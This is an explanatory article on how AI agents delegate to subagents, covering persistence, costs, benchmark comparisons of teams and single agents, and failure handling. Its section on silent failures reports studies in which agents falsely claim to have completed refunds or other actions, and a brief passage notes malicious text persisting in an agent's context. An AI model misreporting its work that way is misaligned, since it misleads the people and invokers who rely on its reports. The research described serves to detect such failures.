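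Teams also use more tokens than a single session, and usage grows with the number of active teammates. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates and about five or six tasks each. It recommends a single session or ordinary subagents when tasks must happen in sequence or depend heavily on one another.

While the feature is on, most subagents that Claude names in an interactive session start as teammates. Claude sometimes names a subagent just to be able to message it later, so a user can get a team without asking for one.

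### When the invoker has gone

Suppose the billing agent cannot decide on a refund until the customer's bank replies, which takes two days. By then the customer has closed the chat. Who receives the bank's answer depends on how the shop has arranged its agents.

If the shop runs its agents in Claude Code with a staff member at the terminal, the billing agent belongs to the support agent's session. If the staff member tries to exit while it is running, Claude Code warns them that the billing agent's work will stop. If they exit anyway, no agent receives the bank's answer. They can resume the session later and ask Claude to continue, but nothing will prompt them to.

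The billing agent might have started its own subagent to watch for the bank's notice. In an interactive terminal session, the billing agent would wait for this watcher and pass its answer to the support agent. In a scripted run, the billing agent could report "waiting for the bank" and end, and the watcher would report directly to the support agent when the notice arrived.

The support agent did not write the watcher's task and may not know what the watcher's report is for. If the report reads "Reversal confirmed, 3 March", the support agent has to work out which order it concerns and whether it rules out a refund. A good task message from the billing agent would ask the watcher to include the order number and the decision that depends on the answer. This arrangement also works only while the support agent's conversation is open, since the watcher has nowhere else to report.

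The staff member could instead move the support agent's session to the background. Background sessions run under a separate supervisor process, so they continue after the terminal closes. Anthropic counts a session with a running subagent as working, and the supervisor keeps the session running. The support agent would receive the billing agent's report two days later and could act on it.

Finally, the billing agent could have been an independent background session from the start. The staff member would then see its result in agent view, a screen that lists background sessions, but the result would not enter the support conversation automatically. Since August 2026, sessions have also been able to message each other. According to Anthropic, a message contains only text that Claude writes, not the sender's history or files, and the receiving session may hold it for the user's approval or refuse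 it.

| Arrangement | Who receives the bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Subagent in a session that the staff member closes | No one |
| Watcher under the billing agent, interactive session | The billing agent, then the support agent |
| Watcher that outlasts the billing agent, scripted run | The support agent |
| Support session moved to the background | The support agent |
| Billing agent as an independent session | The staff member |

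The answer does not reach the customer in any of these cases, because she has left the chat. The shop needs another way to contact her, such as email, and some agent or employee whose job is to use it.

Shutting down the computer stops a Claude Code background session, which does not restart by itself. Agent view then shows the session as failed if it made progress within the past 48 hours, and as stopped otherwise. In either case, the user can resume it unless Claude Code has deleted the saved conversation.

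It would be safer for the billing agent to write "refund depends on bank's reply" and its agent ID in the order's notes, then finish instead of waiting. When the notice arrived, the shop's software could resume the session and ask Claude to continue with that billing agent. If the reply took six weeks, the transcript would probably be gone, but a new billing agent could start from the notes.

Finishing is also much cheaper than checking repeatedly. An agent with 50,000 tokens of history that checked for the notice every hour for two days would make at least 48 model calls and send 2.4 million tokens. A five-minute cache would expire between checks, so at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $5 per million input tokens, the calls would cost at least $12. Sending the same history once, when the notice arrives, costs $0.25.

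### What persistence saves and costs

Resuming a delegate mainly saves the invoker from having to brief a new one. The resumed billing agent still has the order, the charges and its reasons for the refund, along with details that a short report leaves out, such as which records it searched without finding anything.

Whether resuming an agent saves money depends on the cache, as with a fork. If the customer's question comes after the cached history has expired, starting a new agent with a short brief may cost less than resuming the old one.

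However, a long history may contain facts that are no longer true. If the billing agent saw on Monday that a charge was only a hold, it might repeat this on Wednesday without checking whether the shop had since collected the money. The support agent can prevent this by telling the billing agent to look up the charge again. Some of the information the harness supplies also goes out of date. For example, a Claude Code subagent may receive a list of other agents when it starts, but that list does not include agents named later.

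Cai and colleagues treat this as a security problem too. They note that an agent with a continuing conversation accumulates context, so malicious text that enters it once can affect every later task. An agent that ends after one task doesn't carry the text forward, although corrupted starting instructions would affect every new copy.

A subagent's history can also outgrow the context window, in which case Claude Code compacts it, as it does the main conversation. *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026) claims that compaction most often loses an agent's role, the finer points of its decisions and its unmet commitments, but gives no measurements to support this. The billing agent's compacted history could, for example, omit the rule that it may refund at most $60.

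Wang's remedy is to keep each agent's important state in files, so that the agent itself can be temporary. Each agent has a directory for its role, working notes, unfinished commitments and completed jobs. After a restart, a command creates new teammates that read these files. This goes further than Claude Code's own team recovery, which can restore the task list but not the teammates that were working on it. The new teammates rely on a summary an earlier agent wrote, so they lack whatever it left out. Wang presents the system as a design manual, without experiments showing that rebuilt teams work better.

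Ke describes a more drastic way to deal with a full context. An agent in Quine can save its progress in environment variables or files, then replace itself with a fresh copy. The copy continues the same task with an empty context, so it has only the progress that the agent saved.

Finally, persistent agents are easy to forget. Finished subagents and idle teammates use no tokens, but a background session with a repeating task keeps using them. Claude Code's supervisor shuts down a finished session after about an hour, but a scheduled task counts as work, so a session with one isn't shut down for being idle. A user who has closed the terminal might not notice the repeated checks until they see the bill.

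Agents can disappear from view while they still exist. Claude Code hides idle teammates from its panel 30 seconds after every agent there becomes idle, but they can still receive messages. An invoker can also lose track of its delegates if compaction removes their IDs from its context. In OpenAI's hosted service, the list_agents action returns the whole tree, with each agent's status and the last task message it received, so the invoker can find a forgotten delegate and interrupt it.

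## Which delegation model does better in experiments?

Recent experiments on delegation mostly test call-and-return. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compares the foreground and background forms of call-and-return on ProgramBench, a set of 200 programming tasks. In each task, the agent gets a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code. The agent must run the program to find out how it behaves, then write a new one that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the result from 0 to 1.

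A lead agent delegates through one tool, which can start a new worker or resume an earlier one. The lead can create up to five workers. Delegation is either blocking (in the foreground) or asynchronous (in the background). In the asynchronous form, the harness attaches each worker's report to a later tool result.

The researchers also varied the instructions. The short version mostly explained how the delegation tool works. The long version told the lead to plan, implement and verify, and to use workers in all three phases. A single agent received either no extra instructions or a matching three-phase version. The table gives averages over three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three OpenAI models in the main experiments.

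| Instructions | Arrangement | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Workers' share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Single agent | 0.521 | $0.24 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Short | Asynchronous team | 0.559 | $0.91 | 2.6 | 46% |
| Short | Blocking team | 0.618 | $1.28 | 6.5 | 66% |
| Long | Single agent | 0.577 | $0.38 | 2.5 | 0% |
| Long | Asynchronous team | 0.632 | $2.55 | 7.6 | 51% |
| Long | Blocking team | 0.631 | $2.29 | 9.5 | 66% |

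With short instructions, the blocking team scored about 6 points higher than the asynchronous team but took two and a half times as long. The asynchronous lead often acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers had finished, much like the agents in Async-RBench. The long instructions required it to collect every report first, and the score gap disappeared. The asynchronous team then took a fifth less time than the blocking team but cost about 11% more.

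The 6-point gap appeared only with Sol. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, the two versions scored almost the same even with short instructions, and the asynchronous teams were faster. Whether the lead waits therefore seems to affect time more than quality, as long as it reads every report before finishing.

All the teams in the table beat the single agent with the same kind of instructions, but they cost roughly four to seven times as much. The paper doesn't give total token counts, so the dollar figures are the best guide to how much text the models processed. Better instructions also improved the score more cheaply than some teams did. The single agent with long instructions scored 0.577 for $0.38, while the asynchronous team with short instructions scored 0.559 for $0.91.

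### What the extra workers contribute

Samway and colleagues then told the lead to delegate only one phase and do the rest itself. A blocking team that delegated only planning scored 0.634, matching the team that delegated everything, and cost half as much, at $1.12 per task.

Compared with the single agent on long instructions, delegating planning raised the score by 5.7 points and the cost by $0.74 per task. That is $148 over 200 tasks, or about 3.8 points per extra $100. Delegating all three phases raised the score by 5.4 points for an extra $382, or 1.4 points per extra $100.

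Planning workers can also run on a cheaper model. With Sol as the lead and Luna as the planners, the blocking team scored 0.601 at $0.40 per task, compared with 0.577 at $0.38 for Sol alone. When Luna workers wrote the code instead, the team scored only 0.564 at $0.43.

The number of workers mattered in a similar way. In single runs with 2 to 16 Luna workers, adding planners kept raising the score, while adding implementers or verifiers stopped helping after four. Each planner ran the original program about seven times regardless of team size, so larger teams learned more about it. Extra implementers only divided the same plan into smaller pieces, and the lead did no more final checking when it had more pieces to join.

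These results depend on the task. ProgramBench hides the specification, so exploring in parallel helps. On Commit0-Lite, where the agent receives the file layout, empty functions and tests, delegating implementation was the best choice in eight of ten settings. That benchmark has only 16 tasks, and each setting had one run.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 with short instructions rarely delegated, and its teams scored the same as a single agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but its teams scored no better than Haiku alone and cost about twice as much. In a smaller test on 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points from an asynchronous team at 2.3 times the cost.

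### Tasks that gain from coordination and tasks that lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, several agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out work over several rounds, checks the results and combines them. This is the closest of the four to call-and-return.
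- In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other agent until they reach agreement.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also some direct messages between agents.

The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and none is newer than 2025. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for two of the team designs.

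| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
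| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide into independent parts. One agent can read the news and regulatory announcements, another can read company filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings.

All four team designs did much worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, where tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and makes the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up the recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

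Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on web search (+9%) and office tasks (+6%), but these gains were small. Across all benchmarks and team designs, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average, but results ranged from +81% to −70%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The results on PlanCraft and Finance Agent fit this, but on Terminal-Bench the single agent was well below 45% and the centralised team still did worse.

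The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The threshold is the ratio of two regression coefficients, 0.040 for the number of agents and 0.236 for the rate at which the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent improves. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so its true value could be zero or negative, which would change the threshold.

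After correcting for having results from only six benchmarks, the researchers treat the second coefficient as a tendency, not a confirmed effect. The single agent's score remained a significant predictor, but this mainly shows that some tasks are easier for every design. It does not show that teams help less on easy tasks.

The regression picked the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice. It was less accurate at predicting success rates on a benchmark that was not in its data. Some samples were also small, with 20 tasks per combination on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so each of those results has a typical margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

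### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Kim and colleagues use two measures of "error amplification", and later papers do not always say which one they are citing.

The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. On average, single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and independent teams failed on 63.0%, so the factor for independent teams is 63.0 / 53.4, or 1.18. The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this factor, but the same calculation for centralised teams gives 1.01.

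The figures 17.2 (independent teams) and 4.4 (centralised teams) are trace-level factors. The researchers estimate them from the tokens in each run's records and define them as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The factor is 7.8 for decentralised teams and 5.1 for hybrid teams.

The factor of 17.2 for independent teams cannot be a ratio of failure rates. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. The factor of 4.4 for centralised teams is not a ratio of failure rates either, since they failed about as often as the single agent.

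The trace-level factor is also hard to interpret. Agents in an independent team never coordinate, and the paper's error classification records no coordination failures for them, yet they have the highest factor. Elsewhere the researchers instead attribute this high factor to individual mistakes reaching the final answer unchecked. In their regression, the factor did not significantly predict performance once they controlled for the other measures. The comparison may still indicate that an orchestrator's checks prevent some wasted work, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

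### Do models know when to delegate?

In the studies so far, researchers largely decided when and how agents would delegate. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the model and compared its choices with a plan written in advance. Their 166 tasks resemble office work, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation. They judged that 89 tasks would benefit from delegation and that a single agent could handle the other 77 efficiently. For each task, they also recorded which subagents an ideal plan would use.

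Each of eight models ran with a set of specialised subagents, then as a single agent with the same basic tools. All the delegation was call-and-return. The last two columns below convert the paper's indices into ratios, where 1.00 means the same as a single agent. They cover only tasks where the model chose to delegate, and the cost figure covers only those it solved.

| Model | Missed delegation | Unnecessary delegation | Tasks solved, relative to single agent | Cost, relative to single agent |
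|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 1.05 | 2.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 1.03 | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 0.85 | 1.93 |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 0.75 | 1.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 0.74 | 2.65 |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on almost every task, including 93.5% of those that did not need it. It solved about a quarter fewer tasks than it did alone, and the tasks it did solve cost more than twice as much. Kimi K3 was the only model whose success, speed and cost all improved with delegation. It missed half of the opportunities to delegate but rarely delegated without need. The models' results are not directly comparable because each model chose which tasks to delegate on, with MiniMax M3 delegating on 25 and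 GPT-5.6 Sol on 154.

Sol's result here looks very different from its result on ProgramBench, where teams raised its score. The two studies used different harnesses and tasks. On ProgramBench, the most valuable workers explored a program whose behaviour the lead did not know. Many of the MS-Eval tasks involved no such work to delegate.

The available subagents also affected whether the model delegated. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 52.8% of opportunities to delegate when its subagents had general roles such as "explorer" and "coder", and 16.8% when they had specialised roles such as "financial market analyst". But unnecessary delegation rose from 9.0% to 57.1% with the specialised roles. Specialised descriptions seem to have made the model more likely to delegate in general, without making it much better at judging when to do so.

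In another test, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal delegation plan for each task, and it followed the plan closely. On the tasks it solved, it needed about 13% fewer steps than a single agent but cost more than three times as much. Its success rate stayed about the same. For this model, at least, better decisions about when to delegate would save time but would not help it solve more tasks.

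Some of the differences between teams and single agents may be due to chance. The researchers compared 1,328 pairs of runs and classified the team's run as better in 625 and worse in 703. In 559 of these pairs, the main agent had subagents available but did all the work itself, so the differences must come from the added instructions and tools or from ordinary variation between runs.

When the model did delegate, the benefits came mainly from keeping bulky work out of the main agent's context and from working in parallel. In more than half of the cases where a team failed a task that the single agent had solved, a subagent's failure carried through to the final result.

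### Between central and distributed control

A system can also give some of its work to a central controller and let agents decide among themselves how to do the rest. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 settings on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a central agent plans the work, chooses workers and reviews their results. At 1, the agent holding the question can answer it, split it or forward it to another agent.

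Between the two ends, a coordinator breaks the question into units and sends each unit to one of the two systems at random. The setting, d, controls both the size of the units and the probability that a unit goes to the distributed system. Up to 0.5, the units are small and the probability is 2d. Above 0.5, the units are larger and the probability is 2d − 1. At both 0.25 and 0.75, each system gets half the units on average, but the units are larger at 0.75.

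All the experiments used Qwen3-Next-80B and the same five agents, which carried experience from earlier questions. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of reasoning questions. MMLU-Pro appears twice because the agents answered its questions with two different stores of experience.

| Question set | Fully central | Best intermediate setting | Fully distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
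| AIME | 61.9% | 66.7% | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from BBH | 66.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 84.8% | 64.3% |
| RBench-T | 55.8% | 73.0% | 55.4% |
| SMFR | 24.3% | 41.1% | 4.2% |

An intermediate setting did best in five of the six rows, but Peng and colleagues do not conclude that mixing the two systems helped. The best setting sent every unit to the distributed system on the first MMLU-Pro row and nearly every unit to the central system on SMFR.

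Splitting the question may explain more of the gain. Moving the setting from 0 to 0.0001 leaves almost all the work with the central system, but the coordinator now splits the question first. Accuracy rose from 24.3% to 41.1% on SMFR and from 21.7% to 75.0% on BBH. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell slightly, from 61.9% to 60.0%. The system also combines the answers differently at 0.0001, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of splitting.

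The "best of" comparison also favours the middle of the scale, because 13 of the 15 settings lie there and, with only two or three runs each, some will score well by luck. On the first MMLU-Pro row, the best intermediate setting and the fully distributed one had overlapping results. However, splitting the work into small units gave more consistent results from run to run than using larger ones.

The experiments used questions with fixed answers, not long tasks with files and tools, so the findings may not carry over to coding or customer service.

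### Did the studies give each side the same budget?

A team usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so if it scores higher, the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than from delegation.

Anthropic's 2025 account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, reports that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal research test. Anthropic also reported that agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which implies that a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On a web-browsing test, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results, which suggests that much of a team's advantage comes from using more tokens.

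The UK AI Security Institute is more cautious, advising people who build agents for model testing that multi-agent designs often do not beat a simple agent. This fits the PlanCraft and SWE-bench results but not the ProgramBench results, where teams did better but cost more.

None of the four 2026-era comparisons settles the question. Samway and colleagues state that they do not match budgets. Their blocking team with long instructions spent $2.29 per task, which would pay for six runs of the single agent. The agent might be able to choose the best attempt, since it can compare each one with the original program, but the paper does not test this. Its closest result to an equal-cost comparison is the Sol lead with Luna planners, which gained about 2 points for 2 cents more per task.

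In Ding and colleagues' study, the main agent and every subagent each had a 128,000-token context and a limit of 100 steps, so delegating gave the system more total context and steps as well as a different way of working. Peng and colleagues kept the model and the agents the same, but a setting that splits a question into more units generally needs more model calls.

Kim and colleagues say that they gave all the systems the same token budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, but their other figures do not fit this. Centralised teams and single agents succeeded about equally often (46.3% and 46.6%), so with equal tokens their success per 1,000 tokens should have been nearly the same. The paper reports 21.5 for centralised teams and 67.7 for single agents, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens.

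The paper also says that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. Those multiples match its turn counts. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns and a hybrid team 44.3, which is 6.2 times as many. If the token budgets were equal after all, each turn in a hybrid team must have been very short. Either way, the study can't be treated as a clean equal-budget test.

An equal-budget comparison can still miss a main reason to delegate, which is that the work does not fit comfortably in one agent's context. A task of 4,800 tokens is far below that limit, and splitting such a small budget between several agents leaves each with few tokens for reasoning. A fair test would use long tasks and report results at several token budgets, including a single agent that uses as many tokens as the whole team.

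### Models without a controlled comparison

None of these four studies isolates the effect of a handoff, a fork or a persistent subagent. For call-and-return, the only direct comparison of two ways to run the same delegation is between blocking and asynchronous delegates.

The closest match to a handoff is the distributed system in Peng and colleagues' experiment, where an agent can forward a question to another agent. The experiment did not test forwarding separately from answering or splitting questions. The agents also had no customer to talk to, so the experiment cannot show whether a specialist who takes over a conversation serves the customer better than one who reports back.

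All delegates in the ProgramBench and MS-Eval experiments started with a fresh context, so neither experiment tested forks. The case for forks still rests on the cost calculation and on small-model tests of inherited notes.

Of the delegation models, persistent subagents have come closest to being tested. Every team in the ProgramBench study could resume old workers, and with long instructions, Sol did so in 38% to 48% of its delegations. A controlled comparison would remove that option for some teams. Samway and colleagues instead raised the limit on the number of different workers from 5 to 20 in asynchronous teams.

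With long instructions, lead agents then started 2.2 to 3.0 more workers per task and resumed old ones 2.0 to 2.9 fewer times. Scores rose or fell by at most 1.6 points, and cost rose by 5% to 17% in seven of the ten settings. Resuming a worker may therefore be slightly cheaper than starting a new one, with little effect on quality. However, the experiment also changed the number of workers available, so it cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of resuming workers less often.

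Letting workers send messages while they ran did not help either. Sol's scores stayed about the same, and Luna's teams scored 7.1 points lower with long instructions. The harness rejected about half of the messages that Luna workers tried to send, often because they were addressed to an agent that did not exist. Most of the messages that did arrive went to the lead, which would have received the worker's report anyway.

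## What happens when a delegate fails?

When Ding and colleagues' agent teams failed a task that a single agent had solved, a subagent's failure had usually carried through to the final result. Whether another agent can stop such a failure depends on who learns of it. In a visible failure, the harness itself detects that the delegate has crashed, received errors from the model provider, or reached a limit on time or turns. In a silent failure, the delegate finishes normally and reports success, but its work is wrong or incomplete.

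The table uses order 4417, where the customer's bank has already reversed one of two $60 charges. In the visible failure, the model provider returns errors and the billing agent stops before refunding anything. In the silent failure, the billing agent refunds $60 that the bank has already returned to the customer. A fork of the support agent has no payment tools, so its silent failure is a report wrongly stating that the shop still owes her $60.

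| Model | Who learns of the visible failure | Who could notice the silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Call-and-return | The support agent, from an error or a partial report | The support agent, which still has the customer's remark about her bank |
| Handoff | The application that runs the agents, and the customer if it shows her an error | Only the customer or the shop's accounts staff |
| Fork | The support agent, from a notification | The support agent, but its context is almost the same as the fork's |
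| Persistent subagent | The support agent, or a staff member if the support agent's session has closed | The support agent, after each task |

A handoff makes this mistake less likely, because the billing agent reads the customer's remark itself. If it makes the mistake anyway, no other agent checks its work, and a customer who has received $60 too much may not complain. If the billing agent is persistent, the mistake also stays in its history and can affect its next task.

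### Failures the harness can see

When a rate limit or server error stops a delegate in Claude Code, what the invoker receives depends on whether the delegate ran in the foreground or background. If a foreground delegate has already written some text, Anthropic says that the delegation tool returns that text with a note that the delegate did not finish. If it has only made tool calls, the invoker receives an error instead. If the delegate ran in the background, the harness marks it as failed and sends the invoker a message with the error and the delegate's last output.

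The invoker may still not know what the delegate did before it stopped. Suppose the billing agent requests the refund, but the model provider fails before the agent can write its report. The agent has produced only tool calls, so the support agent gets an error that does not mention the refund. If the support agent starts a new billing agent, the shop may refund the charge twice. If the first billing agent had written "Charge B is a duplicate, so I will refund it" before making the request, the support agent would receive that sentence but still not know whether the refund went through. Resuming the failed agent is safer than starting a new one, because its history includes the refund request and any reply.

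Codex's experimental batch tool starts one worker for each row of a data file and exports each row's result, status and last error. A shop that checked 200 complaints this way could see which rows had failed, including any whose worker ended without reporting, and rerun only those. An action also fails if it needs a new approval and Codex cannot ask a person for it. According to OpenAI, the error then goes back to the parent agent.

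Each agent in Quine returns an exit code when it finishes, as Unix programs do, with zero for success and any other number for failure. The agent writes its error messages to a separate channel from its results, and Ke describes a parent reading them and deciding whether to retry, skip or escalate the task. Because the model chooses the exit code, a child can also report that it ran without technical problems but couldn't do the job. However, a child that wrongly concludes it has succeeded still returns zero.

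A delegate that replies directly to the user has no invoker waiting for its result. *Three sub-agent patterns you need for your agentic system* (Farrelly, 2026) describes how a system built on Inngest, a platform for running background jobs, handles failures with and without a waiting invoker. If the invoker is waiting, Inngest retries the delegate and, if the retries fail, raises an error in the invoker. If the delegate replies directly to the user, a system-wide failure handler catches the error and can notify the user because the task includes the conversation details. A handoff system needs a similar handler, since the agent that handed over the conversation is no longer active.

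### Work reported as success

Silent failures seem to be common. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a multi-agent test suite, faulty runs often finish without any clear error signal. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 36% of these failures, the agent's last message claimed it had completed the action, such as processing a refund, although the database showed otherwise. In 44%, the agent admitted it could not do the task, and the rest were unclear.

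The share of failures that agents reported as success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often inferred that an action must have worked instead of checking. The share was just under half for airline and retail tasks but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that a second party with its own access to the records discourages false claims, though the telecom figure rests on only 15 cases in one type of task. All of these agents worked alone, but a delegate's report to its invoker is the same kind of closing message.

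Automatic checks can also miss silent failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-related programming tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which insecure code could still pass its tests. An invoker that relies only on passing tests would accept that code.

### Where the mistakes come from

The best-known classification of these failures is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks into 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. In a delegation, these groups correspond to the instructions each agent gets, what passes between agents, and the check on the finished work. The double repayment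 involves at least two of the groups, because the task message left out the bank's reversal and no agent checked the refund before it went out.

*Maat* (2026), which describes software checks for multi-agent systems, leaves out the frequency of each MAST failure type because the percentages in the latest revision differ from earlier ones. Older claims about which type is most common may therefore be out of date.

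The classification also may not fully apply to delegates that have their own contexts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that some MAST failures, such as losing the conversation history or repeating steps, require a shared process and do not occur when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong for subagents, since a delegate can lose part of its own history when the harness compacts it.

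*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts more specific faults. Agents guessed without adequate evidence in 764 runs, and in 715 they failed to find the right evidence or matched it to the wrong question. In 300 runs, they ignored a relevant result or did not share it with agents that needed it. They misread a result in only 14 runs. An invoker may therefore learn more by asking a delegate which records it searched than by asking it to reread the same record.

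*Dittany* (2026) notes that even when several agents complete their assigned work, part of the user's request may remain unresolved. For example, if a customer asks for a refund, an address change and a copy of her invoice, and the support agent delegates only the first two, both delegates' reports will be correct but she still won't have her invoice.

### Ten delegates and one wrong result

Even a low error rate adds up across many delegates. Suppose ten delegates each check one day's charges, each is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40%.

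If ten delegates each make an error 5% of the time, independently of one another, and the invoker catches 70% of errors, each delegate leaves an undetected error 1.5% of the time (30% of 5%). The chance that at least one wrong result gets through is then 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14%.

| Delegates | At least one wrong result | At least one wrong result after the invoker catches 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
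| 1 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 4% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |

To bring the chance for ten delegates down to 5%, the invoker would have to catch about 90% of errors.

Even 70% may be optimistic for an invoker that only reads reports. Advani had five language models judge whether agents had completed their tasks. When people reviewed the 10% of conversations that the best judge rated most suspicious, they caught only 13% of the false claims of success. At that rate, the 40% in the example would fall only to 36%. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. Current models may do better than these judges, which were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the judges usually had the agent's tool calls and results, whereas an invoker normally has only the report.

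A simple classifier trained on labelled examples caught 72% at the same level of review, close to the 70% in the example. Half of the conversations it flagged were false alarms, and it did noticeably worse on a type of task it had not seen in training. Advani recommends checking important work directly against the system's records. In the shop, the support agent could itself look up the refund before telling the customer.

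### Why delegates' errors are rarely independent

The calculation assumes that delegates fail independently, but the same invoker writes all their task messages, they often run on the same model, and they may read the same faulty document. If the support agent omits a fact from ten task messages, all ten delegates lack it.

At the other extreme, the ten delegates could always be right or wrong together. The chance of at least one wrong result would then be 5% instead of 40%, but all ten would be wrong at once. Both cases average half an error per batch, but shared errors are harder to spot. The invoker can easily notice one result that disagrees with the other nine, but ten matching errors look like confirmation.

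This matters most for forks. If Claude misreads the password rule, as in the login example, and then starts ten forks to test ten pages, every fork inherits the misreading. Claude also compares the results with the same misreading, so the 70% catch rate would not apply to this error. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy and consensus to make agent systems reliable, but a vote among several copies would not help here, because voting can remove only errors that most of the voters do not share.

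Some experimental evidence suggests that errors depend more on the situation than on chance. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested whether agents repeated an action that should happen only once. In 96% of the 868 situations that agents faced twice in separate runs, the agent repeated the action in both runs or in neither. Ten delegates with different tasks would not face identical situations, so their errors would probably be less closely linked.

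### How a retry pays twice

Suppose the billing agent sends a refund request to the payment system and the request times out. The refund may never have started, it may have succeeded but the response was lost, or it may still be in progress. The billing agent gets the same timeout in all three cases, so retrying could issue a second refund, and not retrying could leave the customer without one.

Li tested nine models in a sandbox of simulated billing, email, social media and similar services, with deliberately added faults. The table shows how often the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated an action.

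| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It went through, but the request timed out | 0.5% |
| It went through, but the service returned an error | 8% |
| It was still in progress when the request timed out | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

These models almost always avoided duplicates in the first case because they checked the records before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of such runs. Every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates on faults that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22%, mostly because of the weaker models. An invoker could usefully include such an instruction in its task message.

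Checking the records before retrying a refund does not prevent a duplicate if the first request is still in progress. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can prevent this unless the maximum delay is known. Suppose the agent always retries within ten minutes if the refund does not appear. If the first request takes eleven minutes, every check looks the same as if the request had been lost, so the agent retries and both refunds go through.

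Waiting longer helps only when the delay is predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking avoided both omissions and duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even software that assumed a limit of one hour avoided both in only 84% of runs, and the runs lasted 50 simulated minutes on average.

A better solution is to make the operation idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. Some operations already are, such as setting an order's status to "refunded". For others, the sender can attach a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li let every service accept keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without special software to make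 them. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

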